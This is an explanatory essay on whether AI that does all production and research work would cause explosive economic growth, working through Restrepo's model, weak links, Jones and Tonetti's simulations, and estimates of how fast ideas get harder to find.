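In Restrepo's model, compute does physical work too. The hardware–software model treats machines separately from compute, and its long-run output depends on physical equipment rather than on better instructions. Growiec and colleagues argue that technology can improve instructions indefinitely, but that the laws of thermodynamics prevent it from endlessly reducing the energy needed for physical actions. They count a faster chip as more hardware, not as better technology. If technology could make hardware more productive without limit, they expect growth would keep accelerating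 instead of settling at the growth rate of compute.

Growiec and Prettner expect output growth to rise towards the pace of Moore's law, which they put at 20–30 percent a year. This figure is for general-purpose computing and robots; the compute used to train leading AI models grows much faster. They call an acceleration of this size a technological singularity, although steady growth at that rate would only be exponential.

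Growiec and Prettner also take "full" automation more literally than most. They include managing companies, governing countries and commanding armies among the tasks an economy needs in order to produce. If people kept these tasks, they argue, slow human decisions would become the bottleneck, so growth this fast would require AI to make the decisions too. Restrepo also gives decision-making and national security as examples of possible bottlenecks. A society that wanted people to keep making these decisions might have to accept slower growth, even if AI could make them.

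### Work that only a person can do

In *Discussion*, a comment on Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that a finite amount of compute could replace every kind of work. They give the example of professional sport, where spectators pay partly to see human struggle and achievement. A machine that runs faster than any athlete therefore does not do an athlete's job.

In his slides, Restrepo accepts that the value of art and sport may come from watching people perform, but he doubts that they are bottlenecks, since they compete with entertainment made by AI. He also thinks high pay in sport has more to do with how a culture distributes consumption and status. He remarks that the American football star Tom Brady would have been poor in Colombia. Even if everyone came to see some form of human art as infinitely valuable, only a few people would earn growing wages from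 it.

This is a reasonable answer for sport. Restrepo's result would fail only if people valued an extra match more and more, without limit, as they got richer. The answer is less convincing for care, teaching and companionship, which employ far more people and which some customers may also want from a human.

Thompson and colleagues do not think their objection matters much, because a weaker kind of AGI would be enough for growth. Under their alternative definition, AI only has to master a subset of tasks sufficient for output to grow without limit. They give a class of production functions in which growth in any single task is enough, while the amounts of the other tasks, and the value of an extra unit of each, stay bounded. In such an economy all work is supplementary, and AI that could do just one task would sustain growth.

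However, growth without limit isn't the same as growth in step with compute. Suppose AI can make bread but never wine. Output is then 10√Q for any Q above 100. This has no upper limit, so the AI meets the weaker definition, but output grows only about half as fast as compute. How much is lost depends on how easily bread can replace wine:

- If σ is 2 and output is (√bread + √wine)², the 100 winemakers hardly hold the economy back. Raising compute from 4,000 to 40,000 increases output about 8.2-fold, and output growth approaches the growth rate of compute.
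- If σ is 1, as in the original example, the same increase in compute raises output about 3.2-fold.
- If σ is 0.5, output has a ceiling, and the weaker definition is not met.

Under the weaker definition, Restrepo's growth result therefore holds only if people would readily accept more of what AI makes in place of things it cannot make.

### Constant returns in production and taste

Restrepo's derivation relies heavily on constant returns. But a second bakery needs flour, land and energy as well as bakers, so doubling people and compute might not double output. Thompson and colleagues mention rare earth minerals as an input that could hold growth back even with AGI. Growiec and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that energy and raw materials are cheap and abundant enough never to become a bottleneck.

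Benzell and Fradkin read Restrepo's result as an AK model, which is economists' term for a model in which output is a constant multiple of capital. Such models are known to be sensitive to the power to which capital is raised. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* points out, diminishing returns eventually set in if that power is slightly below 1, and output rises ever faster towards infinity if it is slightly above 1.

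A small departure from constant returns could decide between fading growth and an explosion only if output were reinvested in compute, and Restrepo's model leaves out that reinvestment. If compute grows by 40 percent a year regardless of output, then output grows at a steady rate of about 38 percent a year when it is proportional to compute raised to the power 0.95, and about 42 percent when the power is 1.05.

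Thompson and colleagues also point out that F covers both turning work into goods and services and turning those goods and services into consumers' welfare. Even if production has constant returns, welfare may not rise in proportion to output. People can have enough of something. Some goods are valuable only because others don't have them, so doubling everyone's supply leaves nobody better off. And if people want creative or challenging work for its own sake, full automation could take away something they value.

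Erdil and Besiroglu argue that most people are far from having enough. In most countries, output would have to grow by orders of magnitude to raise the average standard of living to that of the wealthiest residents. If resources were plentiful enough, this growth would take no new technology.

Thompson and colleagues also cite evidence that people spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and entertainment as they get richer, which constant returns in F would rule out. If AI can supply these services with a finite amount of compute, this has a limited effect on Restrepo's result. If customers in the bread and wine economy gradually switched entirely to wine, the compute that used to make one unit of bread would make a quarter of a unit of wine, so output would grow more slowly during the switch. Once the switch was complete, output would again grow in step with compute.

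Output would fall further behind compute if spending shifted towards things that only people can supply. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, although they expect AI capabilities to explode. They argue that such growth requires consumers to keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on "relational goods" or anything else whose production still needs people. Their forecast doesn't cover 2080 or 2100, so it is compatible with Restrepo's long-run result, but the same condition applies in the long run. If customers insisted on wine made by people, no amount of compute could produce it, and output would keep growing at about half the rate of compute.

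## Why output has not grown in step with compute so far

The world's stock of AI chips more than triples each year, while output grows by a few percent. Axios described even the US economy's 4.3 percent annual growth rate in the third quarter of 2026 as rapid (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, November 2026). This gap is consistent with Restrepo's result, which applies only once compute can do all the essential work. Until then, the effect of extra compute on output depends on compute's share of the economy's income.

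### Compute's share of income

Economists use growth accounting to divide growth among inputs. Each input contributes its share of total income multiplied by its growth rate. In the US private business sector, workers have received about 65 percent of income on average since 1950, so 1 percent more labour adds about 0.65 percent to output. The method works because firms in competitive markets pay for each input what an extra unit of it adds to output, which makes the input's share of income equal to the elasticity of output with respect to that input.

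Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put the share that goes to computers at 3.0 percent. Growth accounting uses continuously compounded rates, and a 3.3-fold annual increase corresponds to a rate of 119 percent. If all US computing power grew that fast, it would contribute:

3.0% × 119% ≈ 3.6 percentage points of growth a year

The contribution of AI chips must be much smaller, because the 3.0 percent of income covers all information technology, most of which grows far more slowly. If AI chips accounted for a sixth of that, or 0.5 percent of total income, their growth would add about 0.6 percentage points a year to output growth.

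A modest increase in compute's share of income would raise output growth substantially. If that share were 8 percent and compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, compute would add about 10 percentage points to annual output growth. In Restrepo's fully automated economy, the share approaches 100 percent and output grows as fast as compute.

According to Jones and Tonetti, computing's share of income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s and has fallen since, although a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. The price of computing fell so fast that the economy spends a smaller part of its income on far more of it. They take this as a sign that computing and other inputs are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution, σ, below 1. But their data come from a 2024 release and miss most of the recent spending on AI chips.

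### Unlimited compute in half the economy

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, summer issue), attributes the weak response of output to "weak links", the tasks that limit production because computers have not sped them up. A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. For example, computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

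Jones has since taken leave from Stanford to join the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the AI company Anthropic, according to *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force*, from the university's economic policy institute, SIEPR. He states in his journal disclosure that Anthropic approached him after he had finished the article. Restrepo discloses that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

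The simplest weak-link economy resembles the plant whose output could at most double, however many machines it had. It has two equally weighted tasks and a σ of 0.5. Computers do one task, in quantity C, and people do the other, in quantity P. Output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/C + 0.5/P)

With C and P both at 1, output is 1, and unlimited compute would raise it to 2 by removing the first term. Suppose compute grows 3.3-fold a year and the human task stays fixed:

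| Year | Compute | Output | Growth over the year | Compute's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | – | 50% |
| 1 | 3.3 | 1.53 | 53% | 23% |
| 2 | 10.9 | 1.83 | 19% | 8.4% |
| 3 | 35.9 | 1.95 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 119 | 1.98 | 1.9% | 0.8% |

Compute grows as fast in the fourth year as in the first, but by then its growth adds little to output. In year 3, compute's share of income is close to that of computers in the real economy, and another 3.3-fold increase adds only 1.9 percent to output. The real economy has kept growing partly because people have found new tasks for computers, while this example assumes there are none.

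Jones and Tonetti derive the general version. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that earn a share s of income, and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

When s and σ are both 0.5, this gives the doubling above. Software accounts for about 2 percent of US output, so infinitely productive software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3, their preferred value.

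They also consider cognitive work, which they take to be half of all labour and so a third of the economy. Automating it with infinite productivity raises output by just under a fifth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that Jones, in the newer article, assumes cognitive work accounts for half of all inputs and gets 19 percent. The formula gives the same figure when σ is 0.2.

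These results depend heavily on σ. If cognitive work is a third of the economy, output rises by 50 percent with σ at 0.5, more than triples with σ at 0.75, and becomes infinite with σ at 1. The calculation also assumes that displaced workers add nothing elsewhere. If they could all move into the remaining human tasks and do them equally well, labour in those tasks would double, and the gain with σ at 0.3 would be about 48 percent. Few accountants could quickly become electricians, so the lower estimate, which assumes they add nothing, may be closer in the short run, but the higher one seems more reasonable over a generation.

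### Weak links, past and future

A model with a fixed set of automated tasks can't explain 150 years of steady growth, so Jones and Tonetti let machines take over more tasks as they improve. Within each task, people and machines are perfect substitutes, as in Restrepo's model. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti defend this value with estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour, which mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates also reflect firms' ability to switch tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between the tasks themselves should be lower.

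To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti used OpenAI's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in each decade. By this measure, machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

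In this model, automating a task brings no gain at first, because a firm replaces a worker as soon as a machine can do the task for the same cost. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If it improves 3.6 percent a year faster than the worker would have, its productivity relative to the worker doubles in about 20 years.

This makes the spread of machines to new tasks essential for growth. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had improved just as fast after 1950 but had never taken on another task, the economy would have lost at least 87 percent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain.

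The result is sensitive to a measurement that the paper calls "heroic". With σ at 0.1, the loss falls to 57 percent. If automation proceeded at half the speed Deep Research reported, the minimum advantage of machines over people would shrink from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. A language model's judgement of which tasks were essential in 1957, and of how many firms had automated them, is weak evidence for distinguishing between these cases.

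For the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Better machines raise output, which pays for research, which produces better machines. They run the simulation at two speeds:

- Machines keep improving as they have in private business as a whole. Growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. In 2060, income per person is 13 percent higher than it would have been with steady growth.
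- Machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income reaches infinity before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

In May, Jones (2026) presented newer simulations with somewhat faster growth, in slides that share the article's title. Growth in the second scenario reaches 13 percent, in 2040 according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026).

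Long-run growth depends on whether machines can do the last few tasks. Suppose they can never do 5 percent of tasks, such as comforting a patient with dementia or running a kindergarten classroom. With σ at 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent multiplies output by about 3.6. After that, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the remaining work, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes. In an intermediate case, the share of tasks left to people shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Growth then approaches 19 percent a year even in the slower simulation, though this takes generations.

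In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor accepts the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, because machines would take over the human weak links much sooner. On this view, robots that match a typical worker would arrive around 2030. σ would then no longer limit growth through human labour, but other constraints, such as energy, would limit it instead.

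This is a fair reading of the model, since a low σ slows growth only while people do some of the essential tasks. The evidence for the date is weaker, as it comes largely from the rapid increase in the length of computer tasks that AI can do, and Bayesian Investor assumes that physical work will follow the same pattern. The historical data can't settle this either, because the industry series end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems had much effect on the economy.

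### Waiting for compute or for algorithms

Jones and Tonetti find that automation brings no gain on the first day, assuming that machines get cheaper gradually until they match the cost of a worker. Restrepo describes a transition of this kind, which is limited by compute, and another that is limited by algorithms.

If compute is the limit, AI systems can already do a piece of work, but the economy has better uses for its chips. As compute grows, firms automate the work within each skill in order, from the tasks that need the least compute to those that need the most, and output and wages change smoothly. In the bread and wine economy, for example, programs could make wine from the start but were worth using only once compute reached 400. The value of an extra unit of compute fell gradually from 0.5 to 0.25 and then stayed there.

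If algorithms are the limit, there is plenty of compute but nobody knows how to use it for some essential task. Firms automate the task as soon as a program can do it. Suppose that in the same economy nobody can write a winemaking program until compute reaches 40,000. When the program arrives, output jumps from 2,000 to 10,100 with no new chips. The value of an extra unit of compute rises from 0.025 to 0.25, and a winemaker's wage falls from 10 to 1.

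When compute is the limit, its growing use in new tasks gives some warning of faster growth, but when algorithms are the limit, there may be no warning. An economist studying the bread and wine economy just before the breakthrough would have found output growing half as fast as compute, and could have concluded that it always would.

Restrepo expects the actual path to combine the two, and Thompson and colleagues agree that different tasks will face different limits. A sudden jump of this size is unlikely in practice, because one program would have to remove the last obstacle in the whole economy and every firm would have to adopt it at once. If many tasks become feasible at different times and firms take years to reorganise, the jumps add up to a gradual acceleration.

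### When automation is possible but too expensive

Thompson and colleagues warn that the economy could spend a long time in the phase where AI can do a task but costs more than a person. They write that many tasks today would cost orders of magnitude more with AI. If costs fall too slowly, firms may never find it worthwhile to buy the compute for full automation, and the stock of compute could stop growing.

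Their example from 2025 was ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether an AI system can work out and apply rules absent from its training. The best AI score was 16 percent, compared with an average of 62 percent for people, even though the cost per task had risen more than a thousandfold. They feared that tasks like this might need many more orders of magnitude of compute. The example is now out of date, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

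Costs have also fallen quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

At that pace, AI would take about 2.7 years to match a person's cost on a task where it now costs 1,000 times as much. If costs only halved each year, it would take 10 years. This difference matters for an analysis Thompson and colleagues also cite, which found that people would remain cheaper for decades at work computer vision could already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. Twenty years of halving would cut a cost about a millionfold, so automating some of these tasks must have cost far more than the labour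 it would save.

Falling benchmark costs weaken the discussants' objection more for work that consists mainly of computation than for other work. A hospital that automates part of its care may also have to buy machines, check the results and reorganise its wards, and those costs need not fall 13-fold a year. Cheaper computation also has little effect on output if firms use it only for tasks that machines already do, as the earlier table shows. It affects output most when it makes a new task worth automating.

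### How fast growth might become

Moll and Imas, who doubt that growth will exceed 10 percent a year in the next 10 to 15 years, consider 4–5 percent a more reasonable baseline and stress the enormous uncertainty around it. Standard growth theory, they acknowledge, does allow double-digit growth. An ordinary textbook model can produce a short-term explosion once machines replace labour, because labour no longer causes diminishing returns to capital. Their objection is that this needs five assumptions, all of which must hold:

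1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, rather than on goods that need human contact, scarce physical inputs or messy human jobs.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI does not enable cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. Technology itself grows explosively because AI automates research and development.

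The first two assumptions restate the problem of weak links, first for production and then for spending. The third adds a problem that Restrepo's model leaves out, because the model assumes all output is used. The fourth depends on the scale of the damage, since a cyberattack would have to destroy a very large amount to cancel 10 percent growth.

The fifth condition may not be necessary, since growth in Erdil and Besiroglu's constant-returns model can be explosive without technological progress. Double-digit growth may therefore need fewer conditions than Moll and Imas suggest, though the first three are already hard to meet.

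They also recommend thinking about levels of income before growth rates. Growth of 4.7 percent a year doubles the economy in 15 years, while growth of 16.6 percent makes it ten times as large in 15 years and 100 times in 30. Comparing levels makes it harder to mistake 15 percent growth for a slightly better version of 5 percent. But a result that sounds absurd can still be true. At 2 percent a year, US income per person has risen about 20-fold in 150 years, which few people in the 1870s would have predicted.

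Moll and Imas have bet money that US real output per person will grow by less than 15 percent in every year through 2033. The bet is narrower than their argument. If growth reached 12 percent in 2032, they would win the bet but be wrong about double-digit growth, and a boom that began in 2035 would not affect the bet.

#### The forecasts of AI companies

People at AI companies often predict much faster growth. Moll and Imas quote several of them and cite Tom Cunningham's compendium of growth forecasts for 2025–2035 as evidence that double-digit predictions are common among AI insiders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15 percent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* suggests that growth could reach 30 percent a year or more in the decade ahead.

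Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice. Moll and Imas read the phrase as growth of 100 percent a year, but it could also mean several doublings over the decade. Three doublings would require growth of about 23 percent a year, and two would require about 15 percent, the top of Amodei's range.

Anthropic has modelled three economic scenarios, which Nolan (2026) covered for *Fortune* in *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*. Moll and Imas note that growth stays well within single digits in the "modest" and "substantial" scenarios and reaches double digits only in the "extreme" one. The figures given by Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, therefore correspond to the fastest scenario.

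Moll and Imas suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. This is plausible because a software company has fewer of the weak links that slow a builder or a hospital. Economists may also rely too much on a past in which no technology could do every kind of work.

Some economists are less sceptical. More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a statement that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. AI & Tech Brief's *AI's economic reckoning* lists Joseph Stiglitz and the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke among the signatories. Because the statement is about what could happen, it is compatible with Moll and Imas's view that such a transformation probably won't happen soon.

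### What current data can show

The US growth rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026 partly reflects the construction of AI infrastructure. Axios attributes the government's upward revision of the figure to consumer spending and business investment in the AI build-out. Building a data centre adds to measured output whether or not the centre later makes anyone more productive.

Productivity figures are a better guide to what AI does once firms use it. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026), in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...*, reports that output per hour was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years, close to the long-run growth of US income per person, and about half the starting rate in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation. So far, the data look more like their slow simulation.

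Surveys suggest that most firms have barely begun to use AI:

- A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune (December 2026) reports in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60 percent.
- Gallup (November 2026), in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily.
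- In *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey (August 2026) found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before.

These figures are evidence against the idea that an economic explosion has already started. They also make double-digit growth within a year or two look unlikely, because firms would have to adopt AI much faster than they have so far. But they are not a test of Restrepo's claim about an economy where compute does all the essential work. An economy with weak links grows slowly until machines have taken over nearly all of them, whether or not they eventually take over the rest. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, growth follows almost the same path for 75 years whether machines end up doing every task or people always do a few.

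Income shares might be more informative than growth rates. In that simulation, labour's share of income falls to zero if machines take over all the tasks, but eventually approaches 100 percent if some tasks always need people, because human work is then the only scarce input. The International Business Times (December 2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, puts employees' pay and benefits at 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter. 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Full automation would push the share in this direction, but a small decline has many possible causes, including higher profits in industries that hardly use AI.

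## What changes when compute also does research

In the second half of Restrepo's chapter, compute does scientific research as well as making goods and services. Research raises the level of technology, Z, which multiplies output. Output can then grow faster than compute instead of in step with it. How much faster depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

### How technology comes to follow compute

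Restrepo models research the same way as production and assumes that all of it is bottleneck work. By the same argument as before, compute eventually contributes to every type of research, and the contribution of human scientists becomes negligible.

Let θ be the share of compute that does research, and let A and b be constants. Leaving out the human contributions, the model is:

output = A × Z × (1 − θ) × Q

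growth rate of Z = b × θ × Q × Z^(−β)

The second equation is Jones's research equation with compute in place of researchers and no allowance for duplicated effort. To solve it, multiply both sides by Z^β. The left-hand side is then the speed at which Z^β/β increases, so adding up over time gives:

Z^β = Z₀^β + β × b × θ × (total compute used since the start)

Technology therefore depends on all the research ever done. If Q grows at a constant rate g, the total compute used approaches Q/g. At 30 percent growth, for example, it approaches 3.3 years' worth of computing at the current level. Z^β is then proportional to Q, which makes Z proportional to Q^(1/β), and Z grows at the rate g/β. Since output is proportional to Z × Q, the two growth rates add up:

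growth rate of output = g × (1 + 1/β)

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) put β at 3.1 for the US economy as a whole. With that value, doubling compute eventually raises technology by 25 percent and output 2.5-fold. If compute grows by 30 percent a year, output grows by about 40 percent. If β is 1, doubling compute also doubles technology, and output grows by 60 percent a year. (These rates, like those in growth accounting, are continuously compounded.)

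The economy needs both uses of compute to grow this fast. With β at 3.1, it would grow by 30 percent a year if all compute went into production. If all compute went into research and people made the goods, it would grow by about 10 percent.

Research adds to growth only as long as there are ideas left to find. Jones considers the possibility that there is a best idea, beyond which technology can't improve. Once that idea was found, growth in Restrepo's economy would fall back from 40 percent to 30 percent, the growth rate of compute.

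Compute could dominate research well before it dominates production, because there are few researchers. Jones puts their number at under 10 million worldwide. At Restrepo's 10^15 to 10^18 flops per person, 10 million researchers are equivalent to 10^22 to 10^25 flops. If a quarter of the world's compute did research and the total kept growing 3.3-fold a year, that quarter would match the lower figure about three years after early 2023 and the higher one after about nine. As before, this assumes that AI software can do the work and is about as efficient as the brain.

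### How much compute should do research

Compute used for research adds nothing to output today but raises it later. Restrepo works out the share that a planner would choose in the long run to maximise people's welfare over time:

θ = g / (β × ρ + (1 + β) × γ × g)

Here ρ is the rate of time preference, the percentage by which welfare is discounted for each year of delay, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, doubling consumption adds the same amount to welfare whether people start rich or poor.

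With β at 3.1, ρ at 2 percent, γ at 1 and compute growing by 30 percent a year, the planner devotes about 23 percent of compute to research. The table gives this share for other values of β.

| β | Growth of technology | Growth of output | Share of compute for research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150% | 180% | 82% |
| 1 | 30% | 60% | 48% |
| 3.1 | 10% | 40% | 23% |
| 7 | 4% | 34% | 12% |

Impatience makes little difference, since even a planner with no time preference would choose a share of only 24 percent. γ matters more. If it is 2, the share falls to 12 percent, because people who expect to soon be far richer see less reason to give up consumption now.

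The research share affects the level of output but not its long-run growth rate. Suppose the economy permanently devotes 11.6 percent of compute to research instead of 23.2 percent. Technology ends up 20 percent lower, but production has 15 percent more compute, so output is about 8 percent lower. At 40 percent growth, this puts the economy two and a half months behind where it would have been.

Restrepo also finds that research should get a larger share at first if science lags behind what the available compute could achieve. The share then declines towards its long-run value.

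### Why the growth rate stops rising

Automating research raises the growth rate, but the rise has a limit. In the research equation, Q pushes the growth rate of technology up, while Z^(−β) pulls it down. The growth rate itself changes, in percentage terms, at the rate:

g − β × (growth rate of Z)

The growth rate of technology moves toward g/β, rising if it starts below that level and falling if it starts above. Suppose technology is growing by 1 percent a year when compute takes over research, with compute growing by 30 percent a year and β at 3.1. The growth rate of technology reaches 3.3 percent after five years, 6.8 percent after ten and 8.8 percent after 15, but never passes g/β, which is 9.7 percent here. Over the same period, output growth rises from 31 percent to nearly 40 percent. An economist in year ten would have seen a decade of accelerating growth and might expect an explosion,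 although most of the acceleration would already be over.

A sudden increase in research, by contrast, would cause a burst of growth that slows from the start. If the arrival of AI researchers multiplied research effort by 100 overnight, technology would briefly grow at a rate of 100 percent a year. That rate would fall to 29 percent after a year and 12 percent after five, by which time technology would have improved 3.2-fold.

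*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same kind of equation to estimate how much progress AI could bring in a decade. It assumes that research effort grows fivefold a year once AI matches the human contribution. Technology then improves about 50-fold in ten years, which would take more than 300 years at the usual pace. If research effort kept growing at that rate, technology's growth rate would level off at about 50 percent a year, so three centuries of progress in a decade doesn't require a growth rate that keeps rising.

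If compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year, output in Restrepo's fully automated economy would also grow at a constant rate, almost fivefold a year.

### The claim and its premises

Restrepo concludes that AGI does not necessarily bring an intelligence or growth explosion, because "this requires an exploding amount of compute". In the chapter's introduction he says more definitely that automated science "does not lead to a singularity". The stronger claim is correct within the model, but whether it holds for the real economy depends on the model's premises. In the model, AI can do all production and research work with a finite amount of compute, and both have constant returns to scale, so each becomes proportional to the compute assigned to it. The compute needed per unit of work eventually settles above zero, so those proportions cannot improve forever. Because compute grows at a constant rate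 g that nothing else in the model affects, and β is above zero, technology growth settles at g/β and output growth at g × (1 + 1/β).

This proves only that steady growth in compute leads to steady growth in output. The broader claim that an explosion requires exploding compute covers every possible path of compute, and it follows from the equation for Z^β. If the economy has used a finite amount of compute by some date, technology is finite at that date, and so is output. A singularity in output therefore requires infinite compute.

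A milder explosion, in which the growth rate rises without limit, also needs compute growth to rise without limit. With a constant research share, technology can never grow faster than its starting rate or the fastest compute growth rate so far divided by β, whichever is larger.

### What happens if ideas do not get harder to find

All of this depends on β being positive. If β is zero, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the amount of research, so when compute grows exponentially, the growth rate does too. Technology then grows double exponentially, and its growth rate rises without limit but there is no singularity.

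If β is negative, each discovery makes the next one easier, and even a constant amount of compute leads to a singularity. If β is −0.5 and technology initially grows by 1 percent a year, the singularity arrives after 200 years with constant compute, or in under 14 years if compute grows by 30 percent a year.

The next table shows the growth rate of technology for several values of β. In each case, the rate starts at 1 percent and compute grows by 30 percent a year.

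| β | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 29% | – | Singularity in year 14 |
| 0 | 20% | 403% | Rises without limit |
| 0.2 | 18% | 110% | 150% |
| 1 | 12% | 28% | 30% |
| 3.1 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 9.7% |

Growth settles at a steady rate whether β is 0.2 or 3.1, but for the first ten years a β of 0.2 is hard to tell apart from a β of zero. Any positive β rules out an explosion, though the speed of growth that people would experience depends on how large β is.

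### The evidence that ideas get harder to find

Bloom and colleagues tested whether β is zero, as it was in many earlier growth models. If it were, a constant number of researchers would produce constant percentage growth. They defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. They estimated that number for the whole US economy by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the wages of highly educated workers.

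In the 2017 working paper, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed somewhat, so research productivity had fallen 41-fold. Productivity halved about every 13 years, and the economy had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate.

The estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the growth rate of technology. For the economy as a whole, this is roughly 5 percent divided by 1.5 percent. The working paper gives a more exact value of 3.4, slightly above the later 3.1. The same division explains the low β of 0.2 in chipmaking. Research productivity there fell even faster, by about 7 percent a year, because the industry was using up ideas quickly as chip density grew by 35 percent a year.

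Figures for the whole economy could mislead, because if researchers spread out over more and more products, research on each product might be as productive as ever. So Bloom and colleagues also examined individual crops, medical treatments and firms. Research productivity fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in their sample. The average firm-level estimates of β ranged from 0.9 to 1.8, depending on how they measured a firm's growth. These are lower than the estimate for the whole economy. With β at 1.1, compute growth of 30 percent would give output growth of 57 percent.

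Exceptions include cotton, where one of two measures gave a β of −0.9, and cancer research, which became more productive between 1975 and the mid-1980s before its productivity fell. Ideas can evidently get easier to find in a single field for a while, but the data don't show this happening in the economy as a whole.

Other estimates of β differ more on its size than on whether it is positive. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, describes a meta-analysis that found only weakly diminishing returns to a larger stock of ideas. In Restrepo's notation, this suggests β is positive but may be well below 3. A second meta-analysis found fairly strong diminishing returns to doing more research at the same time, which is the duplication of effort that Restrepo leaves out.

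Leaving out duplication may matter less than it seems. With duplication, the growth formula becomes g × (1 + λ/β), where λ is below 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets λ at 0.75 and accordingly lowers β to 2.4. Compute growth of 30 percent then gives output growth of 39 percent. This is almost the same as before because historical data on research effort and growth mainly determine the ratio of λ to β, and the formula uses λ and β only as that ratio.

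A review for the OECD found considerable agreement that steady percentage gains have tended to require ever more research, but intense debate over what this means. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, the measured β partly reflects obstacles between a discovery and its use. Automated research would not necessarily remove those obstacles, and Z in Restrepo's model rises only when new knowledge makes production more efficient.

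A more serious difficulty is that all these estimates come from human research. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Benjamin Jones, who found that inventors now file their first patents at a later age and work in larger teams. He argued that people have to learn more and more before they can add anything new. AI systems might avoid much of this burden, because one system can learn a field and then run as many copies. β could therefore be lower for AI than for people, but it would probably still be positive, because faster learning doesn't supply new easy discoveries to replace those already made.

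### The two premises that matter most

If β is positive, a discovery in Restrepo's model affects later research only by making the next discovery harder. Better technology raises the output of goods and services, but it neither increases the supply of compute nor makes AI researchers more efficient in the long run. The premises about compute growth and the amount of compute AI needs to do work rule out both effects, so his argument depends mostly on them.

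If AI researchers found a way to make chips at half the cost, firms in a real economy would probably buy more chips and use some of them for more research. In the model, compute would still grow at the rate g, because nothing in the economy can change that rate. Thompson and colleagues single out this assumption in their comment on the chapter and urge economists to build models in which the economy produces its own compute.

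Suppose researchers find an algorithm that halves the compute needed for every research task. This has the same effect on research as doubling the compute assigned to it. In the model, such improvements can continue only until the compute needed for each task reaches its final value. If it could keep falling towards zero, the effective amount of research could grow faster than the stock of chips, and a finite amount of compute would no longer guarantee a finite level of technology.

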